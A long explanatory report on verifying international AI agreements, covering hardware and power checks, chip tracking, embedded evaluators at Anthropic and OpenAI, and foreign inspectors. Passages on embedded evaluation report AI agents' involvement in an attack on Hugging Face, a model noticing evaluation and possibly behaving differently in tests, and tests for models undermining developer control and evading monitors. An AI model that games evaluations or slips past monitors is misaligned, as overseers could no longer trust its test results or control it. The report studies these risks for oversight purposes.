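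Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models eventually need a big cluster. Scher suggests reviewing every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a new method, but using it in one of these runs would risk exposing the team. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut the effort spent on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher calls this figure speculative.

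### Six layers of checks

Every method so far has a gap that a determined government could exploit. To address this, Baker and colleagues proposed in July 2025 combining six largely independent kinds of evidence, which they call layers. They had rivals such as the United States and China in mind, and an ally that only wants to know which model its hospitals are using needs much less.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How a violator might escape | What could still catch the violator |
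|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Every job the chips run | Exploit a flaw or hidden weakness in the chip | Separate devices; staff who know about the tampering |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Encrypt the traffic or use connections without taps | Power readings; chip records |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Unexplained power use, or jobs that nobody can reproduce | Keep the secret work within the margin of error | Chip records; network taps |
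| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that employees know about | Use a small, loyal team | Sensors; foreign intelligence |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Choose and coach good liars | Whistleblowers; technical records |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and data centres | Keep the project small and well guarded | Chip tracking; whistleblowers |

At each layer, B has to check four things: whether the developer described its declared work accurately, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centres are doing anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A violator will look for the weakest check. If B has a 90% chance of detecting a violation with each of the first three checks and a 20% chance with the last, its chance of catching a clever violator is about 20%, and money spent improving the first three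 would be wasted.

Additional layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each catch 70% of violations will together catch 91% if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if one hidden weakness in a chip defeats both. This is why Baker and colleagues want checks to use devices separate from the AI chips, and people as well as machines.

People can also expose an attack on the machines, because someone has to find the weakness, alter the chip or disconnect the sensor. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. Governments could make that more likely by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. Scher suggests following a US financial regulator's programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has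 paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

This protection will probably weaken as AI systems take over research, because a secret project will need fewer people. Better lie detection could make interviews with the remaining staff more useful, and Scher suggests funding research on it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that research because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems right, since police anywhere could use a reliable lie detector for purposes unrelated to AI agreements.

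### The data centre that nobody declared

Random sampling works only if B has a complete list to sample from. B can check 300 replies from a log or 22 hours of a declared training run, but it can't sample data centres it doesn't know about. If B searches for secret data centres and finds none, there may still be some that are well hidden. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects them to become more dangerous once AI can do research without human experts.

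Satellite images can show large buildings and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. Neither would reliably find an underground data centre, one inside an ordinary factory, or a project spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check whether a random sample of chips are where their owners say they are.

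Losing track of even a small share of chips would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 0.5% of that many chips, 20,000 would be missing. If those were all H100s, they could do about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. Chips sold before tracking began are an even larger gap, because someone would have to find them and reconstruct who had owned them.

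B will therefore never have proof that no secret data centre exists. It can only make one expensive to hide and likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds its data centre under water to hide it from satellites. The government would have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and employees there might reveal the project.

Intelligence agencies are the only layer that doesn't need the other side's cooperation. IFP wants American agencies to look for unreported data centres much as they track nuclear material. A small country probably can't do this for itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could rely on rivals to watch each other, because the United States and China each have good reason to expose the other's cheating. This gives B little protection if A is the United States and the violation doesn't worry Washington.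 B would also struggle to make a public accusation based on evidence that another country's spies won't let it show.

### How soon could the tools be ready?

Estimates of when a method will be usable depend mainly on whether it needs new AI chips. Ansari rates physical inspection and rough power monitoring as usable now, and chip registries and location checks as needing engineering but no new science. For chips that securely count their own operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough of them are in use. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari published the ratings, that would be between late 2031 and 2034.

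Adding devices to existing chips should be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one such design could be developed and tested in under two years, assuming no wait for a new generation of chips. Their estimate doesn't include manufacturing the millions of devices that Baker and colleagues think the more precise checks may require.

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to advance faster than that. According to IFP, they have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, while METR predicts in a simple forecast that AI will automate over 99% of research tasks by 2032. If either is roughly right, an agreement to slow down would at first have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence and equipment added to existing chips.

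On July 28, 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, which examined the request, counted barely 50 people working on technical verification worldwide. It recommends that CAISI and the industry set up an AI Verification Consortium to:

- provide advanced chips for experiments, since one rack can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions;
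- pay prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as working out from power readings what a chip is doing;
- build a data centre in which outsiders can verify all the work.

IFP also wants research programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. It proposes raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the current amount.

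The most useful of these ideas may be a cheating contest. Teams would receive small computing clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. Most of the methods in this field have not been tested against people trying to defeat them, and a few months of such attempts, with large prizes, would show which methods work.

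IFP argues that without better tools, governments in a hurry would have to choose between large-scale inspections, shutting down data centres and having no reliable agreement. Amodo also wants many more teams to join the field, though as a maker of verification hardware it would benefit from funding for such work. Baker and colleagues warn that the tools themselves could leak secrets or give governments too much control over computing. They recommend checking only the largest users and requiring several parties' approval to switch chips off.

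China would have little reason to trust devices that American agencies had designed and tested alone. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides examine and perhaps develop together. IFP proposes using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, and suggests that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills together. B's institute could join this work before it has any agreement to verify, so that it already understands the devices when someone proposes relying on them.

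## What does an outside evaluator stationed inside a developer do?

An embedded evaluator has a desk and a login at the developer, and can look up much of what B would otherwise have to infer from power meters, sampled replies and fingerprints. If B suspects that a model did better in an internal test than in the official one, the evaluator can read the internal results and ask an engineer about them. The weights and records stay in A, and only a written report leaves. B must then judge how far to trust the evaluator and whether the developer has removed anything important from the report.

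### Why send a person?

Outsiders in other fields already examine confidential material that they may not take away. In American patent cases, one company's experts can read a rival's source code on a secured computer in a law office, where they can't keep copies and someone logs each inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, draws on such cases to argue that AI developers should host evaluators too.

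An evaluator who works on the developer's laptop in the developer's office doesn't need a key for remote access to the models. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere, which makes a network connection harder to guard than a room. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though it only gave access to public models.

An evaluator inside the company can also examine the systems it actually uses, while a remote tester may get an outdated copy. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A remote tester who knew only the percentage would have had little reason to ask about those tests.

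Some evidence exists only while a model is in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. (Apollo is an evaluation group that studies whether models deceive their developers.) Charnock and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned being under evaluation in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in over 20% later. A model may later stop mentioning evaluation but still behave differently in tests. If B's institute gets a score of 12 out of 100, an evaluator who followed the training can warn it not to rely on that score.

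The drawback is that evaluators remember what they see and overhear, and staff may tell them things unrelated to the review. Developers can screen notes, keep evaluators away from unrelated work, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for competitors. A waiting period might therefore have to be required by statute, as it is for bank examiners.

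### Seven things to agree on first

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that an evaluator and a developer should settle before work starts. Their recommendations concern risks from AI that developers use internally.

| Question | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended | Recent incidents exposed gaps here, and outsiders can't judge these things through an interface |
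| Information | The same systems, staff and documents that the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can use; the developer explains any refusal | Each source helps to check the others |
| Duration | Continuous | Models and protections change quickly, so findings go out of date |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | A change can undo an earlier conclusion |
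| Terms | Written rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | The developer can't narrow the access once the evaluator finds something |
| Disclosure | A detailed public report at least every quarter; narrow redactions; a published reply from the developer | Readers can examine the evidence, and the developer can't bury bad news |
| Escalation | To a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body | The findings reach somebody with the power to act |

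B's promise is about release, so its evaluator would need a somewhat different scope, which should include every internal cyber test result and a list of everyone outside the company who can use an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues suggest extending later assessments to the security of weights and to any agreement on the pace of development.

One option they discuss, an exit clause, would be dangerous for B. It lets the developer stop publication of the findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place, when, and for what purpose. It may persuade a nervous developer to take part, but the developer would have most reason to use it when the findings were bad, so B should treat its use as a failed test.

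Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government. They list this as a later extension because developers might refuse to host evaluators on those terms while the arrangement is voluntary.

### The first three engagements

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The employee found several the company hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. METR thought at least one of the weaknesses would have been very hard to notice without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot apparently didn't examine whether staff respond to alarms in time. METR's account describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic refused to fix a weakness. The two sides only tentatively planned a second visit.

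The next engagement was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clarify questions and examine more data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

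According to The Decoder, METR had recently said a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators could question staff and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, though these lacked an estimated 10% of the agents' activity. They couldn't inspect the infrastructure data directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also off limits to its own researchers.

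They were also short of time. Even reading full time, each of the three would have had to finish more than 70 very long transcripts a day. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable", using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. An evaluator working for B should insist on being able to use another company's model for such work.

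The third engagement overlapped with the second. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Somebody accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building. They found new weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had patched those that affected safeguards in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, which a continuous evaluator could have checked by running the same tests again.

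### Who pays the evaluator?

On September 18, six days after Dario Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to do part of that work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

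Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the companies would jointly fund a centre for designing new AI products. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models it is supposed to criticise.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

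1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only a few interests, such as security and privacy.
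4. The company can't retaliate, for instance by suing, and the evaluator's funding survives an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but the company seems unlikely to meet the first condition while it has a large business built on Claude. Anthropic justified paying because the work was urgent, and said the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. It also had few independent groups to choose from. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which is small compared with the Accenture plan.

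David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it does depend on those companies for access. METR acknowledges in its OpenAI report that the investigators worried, while writing it, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. B should expect the same pressure on any evaluator whose host can decline to renew the arrangement.

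### From visits to residence

The first long-term arrangement began in October. Six METR employees now have desks and laptops at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

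METR got the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. If somebody offers B a report from an "embedded evaluator", B should first ask which level of access the evaluator had.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other developers, though the company will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR's team also works apart from its METR colleagues, and even those who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

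OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

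OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from its September promise. The limits matter because an employee with a worry is unlikely to raise it through a channel the employer controls, and hearing such worries is among the best reasons to have an evaluator on site.

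Apollo's part of the programme has the clearest method. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and may publicly explain the limits on their work. They want to know whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

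- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the result. Different claims need different kinds of evidence. For example, a single recorded attempt would disprove a claim that something was never attempted, but a search that finds none can't prove it, especially if the logs are incomplete. Readers learn more than they would from a general verdict because they can see which claims failed and which nobody could check. The approach depends on choosing the right claims, since an evaluator who checks only those may miss other dangers.

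### Inspectors at reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and now keeps at least two at each. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut down.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently inside those with assets above $500 billion. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. If Anthropic refuses a request, METR can complain in public but can't compel anyone to answer.

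Both agencies try to stop inspectors from growing too close to their hosts. NRC inspectors can normally stay at one plant for up to seven years, and the chief examiners of large banks move on after about five. For a year after leaving, certain senior examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. Companies in both industries pay for most of their supervision through compulsory fees to the agency, and they can't choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector. A levy on all large AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way.

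These precautions don't always work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining, even though the NRC had inspectors on site. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. B should therefore ask for evaluators from more than one organisation inside the developer, and for evidence that it can compare with its own tests.

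Rotation is harder in AI because few people have the skills, and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's coworkers who aren't stationed at the developer could review the findings instead. Anthropic separates METR's team from the rest of METR, which would hinder such a review, so at least one reviewer based outside Anthropic would need permission to see the team's work.

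### A report that B can use

Suppose the evaluator in A is a nonprofit that B's institute already knows. METR, for example, works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If everyone on the team is a citizen of A, the developer can show them its technology without a deemed-export licence. Sending the report to B may still count as an export, so someone has to clear it first.

B could borrow Apollo's method and ask the evaluator to examine four claims:

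1. No version of the model has solved more than 20% of comparable cyber tasks in the developer's own tests.
2. The developer gave B its most capable version to test.
3. Nobody outside the company can use a model that B hasn't tested.
4. The safeguards now in use are the ones that passed.

The evaluator marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to check, and gives the evidence. On the day the report is finished, B receives a fingerprint of the full text so that it can detect any later changes. The evaluator should add random characters to the file first, as B does with its tasks, so that B can't work out a blacked-out score by testing guesses against the fingerprint.

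The developer then has ten working days to correct factual errors and mark passages for removal. It may remove only trade secrets, legally privileged material, details that would help an attacker, and confidential information about customers or other outsiders. A's government may also remove anything its export or secrecy laws forbid the evaluator from sending. Nobody may remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and nobody may remove the marks against the four claims unless A's law requires it.

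Each removal leaves a visible gap marked with a number, the category, and the name of whoever asked for it. The evaluator, not the developer, adds a signed statement listing the material removals. A removal is material if reading the missing passage might change someone's judgment of one of the four claims.

Suppose the developer's best internal result was 35%, and it removes the figure as a trade secret. The evaluator marks the first claim as contradicted and the removal as material. B doesn't learn the number, but it knows that the official score of 18 leaves out something material. Under the contract, a contradicted first claim, or a material removal that affects it, should trigger the safeguard test just as a score above 20 would. The developer can then keep its secret but may face a delay. If the developer thinks the removal was trivial, the independent expert named in the contract can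 read the full text in A and answer yes or no on whether it was material.

METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions in its review. METR's August report on OpenAI has a "redaction summary statement" on its first page, which states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. In the monitoring pilot, however, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. B can't assume it will get a redaction statement unless the contract requires one.

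Even an honest statement about redactions covers only what somebody cut from the text. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. B reduces this problem by choosing the claims itself and requiring a mark against each one. A's government might also forbid the evaluator to mention a removal. The contract should therefore treat a late report or a missing statement as if the evaluator had been unable to check any of the claims.

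If the evaluator discovers that outsiders already have access to an untested model, a quarterly report would come too late. The evaluator should tell the developer's head of safety at once, and the board if the problem remains after two days. When it tells the board, the evaluator should also send B a one-line notice that names the claim in doubt, without technical details. That would be enough for B to send the developer a formal notice of breach, and it would contain little that export law could restrict. B should arrange this channel in advance, because whistleblower laws may protect an evaluator who goes to A's authorities but not one who goes directly to a foreign institute.

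## Can a foreign government's inspectors work inside a developer?

An embedded evaluator usually comes from a private group that the developer has agreed to host. B's government might prefer to send its own official. Neither the White House Accord nor the Paris Call provides for this, but states have let foreign inspectors into missile factories and chemical plants since the 1980s, and an AI agreement could copy some of the rules for those inspections.

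### Ally, rival or international body

How much a visiting official may see depends mainly on who else will learn what she saw. A liaison officer from an allied institute works for a body that already tests the developer's models and has little use for its trade secrets. The host has to treat a rival state's inspector as a possible spy, however honest she is, because her government can order her to report everything she remembers. An international inspector answers to a secretariat, which can keep the details confidential and tell member states only whether the developer complied. But the secretariat recruits from its member states, so one of its inspectors may secretly report to her own government.

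| Visitor | Could see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ally's liaison officer | Test results, details of the safeguards, incident records, drafts of the embedded evaluator's reports | Weights, source code, the model's design |
| Rival's inspector | Chips, seals and power readings at declared data centres; fixed answers from software that both sides have examined | Research offices, code, test transcripts, weak points in security |
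| International inspector | The same as the rival's inspector, plus sampled logs and interviews with staff | Weights, military work, code that has no bearing on the question |

International inspectorates can be small. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count about 100 inspectors at the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. An AI inspectorate would have fewer sites to visit but more trouble finding staff, because inspectors at those two agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. B would have the same trouble filling even a single post.

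### What arms inspectors could see

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20, and the Americans checked every truck leaving the factory for these missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah. Neither team had free access to the production halls. They could do their job from outside because a missile has to leave the factory before an army can use it, and inspectors at the gate would notice something that large.

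Guards at the developer's gate would catch very little, because a model can be sent over a cable or carried out on a pocket-sized drive. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up only a terabyte. B could still copy the idea of checking a product at the point where it leaves. B's promise is about release, so its representative could check each model as the developer loads it onto the servers that customers use, and compare its fingerprint with that of the tested version. She would need a complete list of those servers, which is harder to get than a list of factory gates.

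Governments can also fail to agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

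Invented figures show why the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose the instruments picked up 70 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 4% chance of finding it, and seven a 10% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been 37% with three inspections and 68% with seven. Seven inspections might therefore have deterred a long series of tests, but probably not a single test. A and B could avoid haggling over the number of checks by first agreeing on how large a violation they want to catch and how sure they need to be, and then calculating how many checks that takes.

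The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules, known as managed access, for protecting secrets during an inspection. The host state may cover sensitive equipment, clear papers off desks, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random rather than see them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to an area. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is going on there.

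| In a chemical plant | At an AI developer | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a machine | Black out lines of code | A covered machine still has a visible size and pipes; a hidden line could do almost anything |
| Keep some rooms closed | Keep some folders or projects closed | Staff can move files into a closed folder in seconds |
| Inspectors pick rooms at random | Inspectors pick jobs or days from a log | A building plan is easy to check for missing rooms; a log is not easy to check for missing jobs |
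| Log off the computers | No equivalent | The computers are what the inspectors came to see |
| Test only for listed chemicals | Run an agreed program that answers one question | Nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities |

Random selection and limited analysis therefore transfer best. The duty to offer other proof also transfers, and it may be the most useful rule because refusing then takes the host some effort.

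The assumption from weapons inspections that applies least to AI is that inspectors will recognise a violation when they see it. In work described by War on the Rocks, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of AI chips is about as easy to find as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to judge as a fermenter's. Inspectors would also need new instructions often. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

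*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines who did the inspecting under past treaties, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms from treaties made between 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party treaties. An institution did the inspecting in almost half of the mechanisms from treaties with more members. Institutions also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge checks, which investigate a suspected violation, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. One treaty can supply many mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms represent far fewer independent decisions. The data also cover only what the treaties allowed, not whether inspectors caught anyone.

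The pattern still makes sense for AI. If only two countries have an agreement, each can send its own inspectors. If twenty countries want assurance about the same developer, it can't host twenty teams, so inspectors from one neutral body are more practical. The developer's government would also find that body's accusations harder to dismiss as political. But someone has to request the inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states rarely do so when the suspect has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically.

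### Opening the whole laboratory

A proposal published in August 2026 would do without most of these protections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls it whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies to enforce an agreed slowdown, above all a limit on AI systems that design their successors. They would be able to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees, walk through data centres, and have AI agents search the records for violations. The plan depends on four premises:

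- Broad read-only access is enough to detect violations.
- The companies' secrets leak anyway, so inspectors would add little to the loss.
- Counting chips would reveal hidden projects.
- Both states would want the arrangement.

Inspectors could check compliance with some rules using read-only access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An inspector could search the job records for research teams that used the new model too early. The safety exception would be harder to check, because she would have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety.

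The bigger weakness is that the developer keeps the records. Companies probably don't falsify their logs today, because they use them to run their own business. Once a foreign inspector relies on those logs, a developer that wants to cheat has a reason to give forbidden jobs harmless names or run them on machines that keep no logs, and its government might help. Even METR's investigators, whom OpenAI had invited, received incomplete records.

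Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could start now. They disagree more about secrecy than about technology. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that any checks must keep that work secret, which requires new equipment. Inspectors who may read everything need much less equipment. Whether inspections can work now therefore depends on whether states can accept giving inspectors that access.

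### Would inspectors learn much that spies don't?

AI Frontiers argues that the loss would be small because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers. Some evidence supports this. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which suggests that intruders had many possible ways in.

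But an inspection would give a rival much more than these leaks do. Distillation doesn't show how the developer trained the original model, which experiments failed or what the company plans next. A spy may get fragments of this, but an inspector with access to all the code and messages would have a complete, current account, and engineers would have to answer her questions.

How much a developer loses through inspection also depends on how quickly its methods would leak anyway. If a new training method would take $d$ months to leak to a rival, but inspectors would see it at once, the developer loses $d$ months of advantage. If $d$ is a few weeks, AI Frontiers is right. Nobody has published a good estimate of $d$, but according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Some of that lead comes from better chips, which inspection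 wouldn't transfer. If half of it comes from methods that leak slowly, inspection could eliminate several months of the lead.

Developers are also trying to make $d$ longer. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. If these measures work, inspectors would add more to the loss each year.

A competitor that only wants to catch up cares mostly about methods, but the host also has to consider what inspectors learn about its defences. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in War on the Rocks, argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival can also show it what to attack in a later crisis. METR's employee found holes in Anthropic's monitoring and told the company, but a Chinese inspector who found the same holes might tell Beijing. Inspectors on both sides would keep such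 knowledge after the agreement ended.

A lead matters less while both sides are moving slowly, but a government has to plan for the slowdown's collapse. Between rivals, the claim that little more would leak is therefore the least convincing part of the plan, though it is more convincing for records of chip use than for code and messages. War on the Rocks recommends separating the finding on compliance from the surrounding information, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Even then, a long series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems may extract more from the stored data than today's can.

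### Can inspectors find what nobody declared?

AI Frontiers proposes finding hidden projects by having the few companies that make advanced chips hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips in declared data centres, and also check satellite images and electricity use. The method is sensible, but the records would have to be almost perfect, since 0.5% of the chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023 would be enough for a large secret training run.

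Chip records are still far from perfect. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US authorities are investigating a chip executive for possible smuggling. Chinese companies have also used chips in other countries remotely, which a count inside China would miss. The US government moved to restrict this in mid-November. At the end of that month, Congress was still negotiating a proposal to track NVIDIA chips sold abroad more closely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need records from Chinese factories too.

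Better training methods let a developer get more ability out of the same number of chips, so a project too small to be counted may become dangerous later. Inspectors could lower the limit, but they would then have many more sites to visit.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

AI Frontiers expects both governments to want inspections after a bad enough scare, because rogue agents or AI-assisted terrorism could harm either country wherever the technology came from. It notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases even in tense years. However, War on the Rocks argues that a government that believes a large lead in AI would be decisive and lasting has no reason to accept monitoring that warns its rival.

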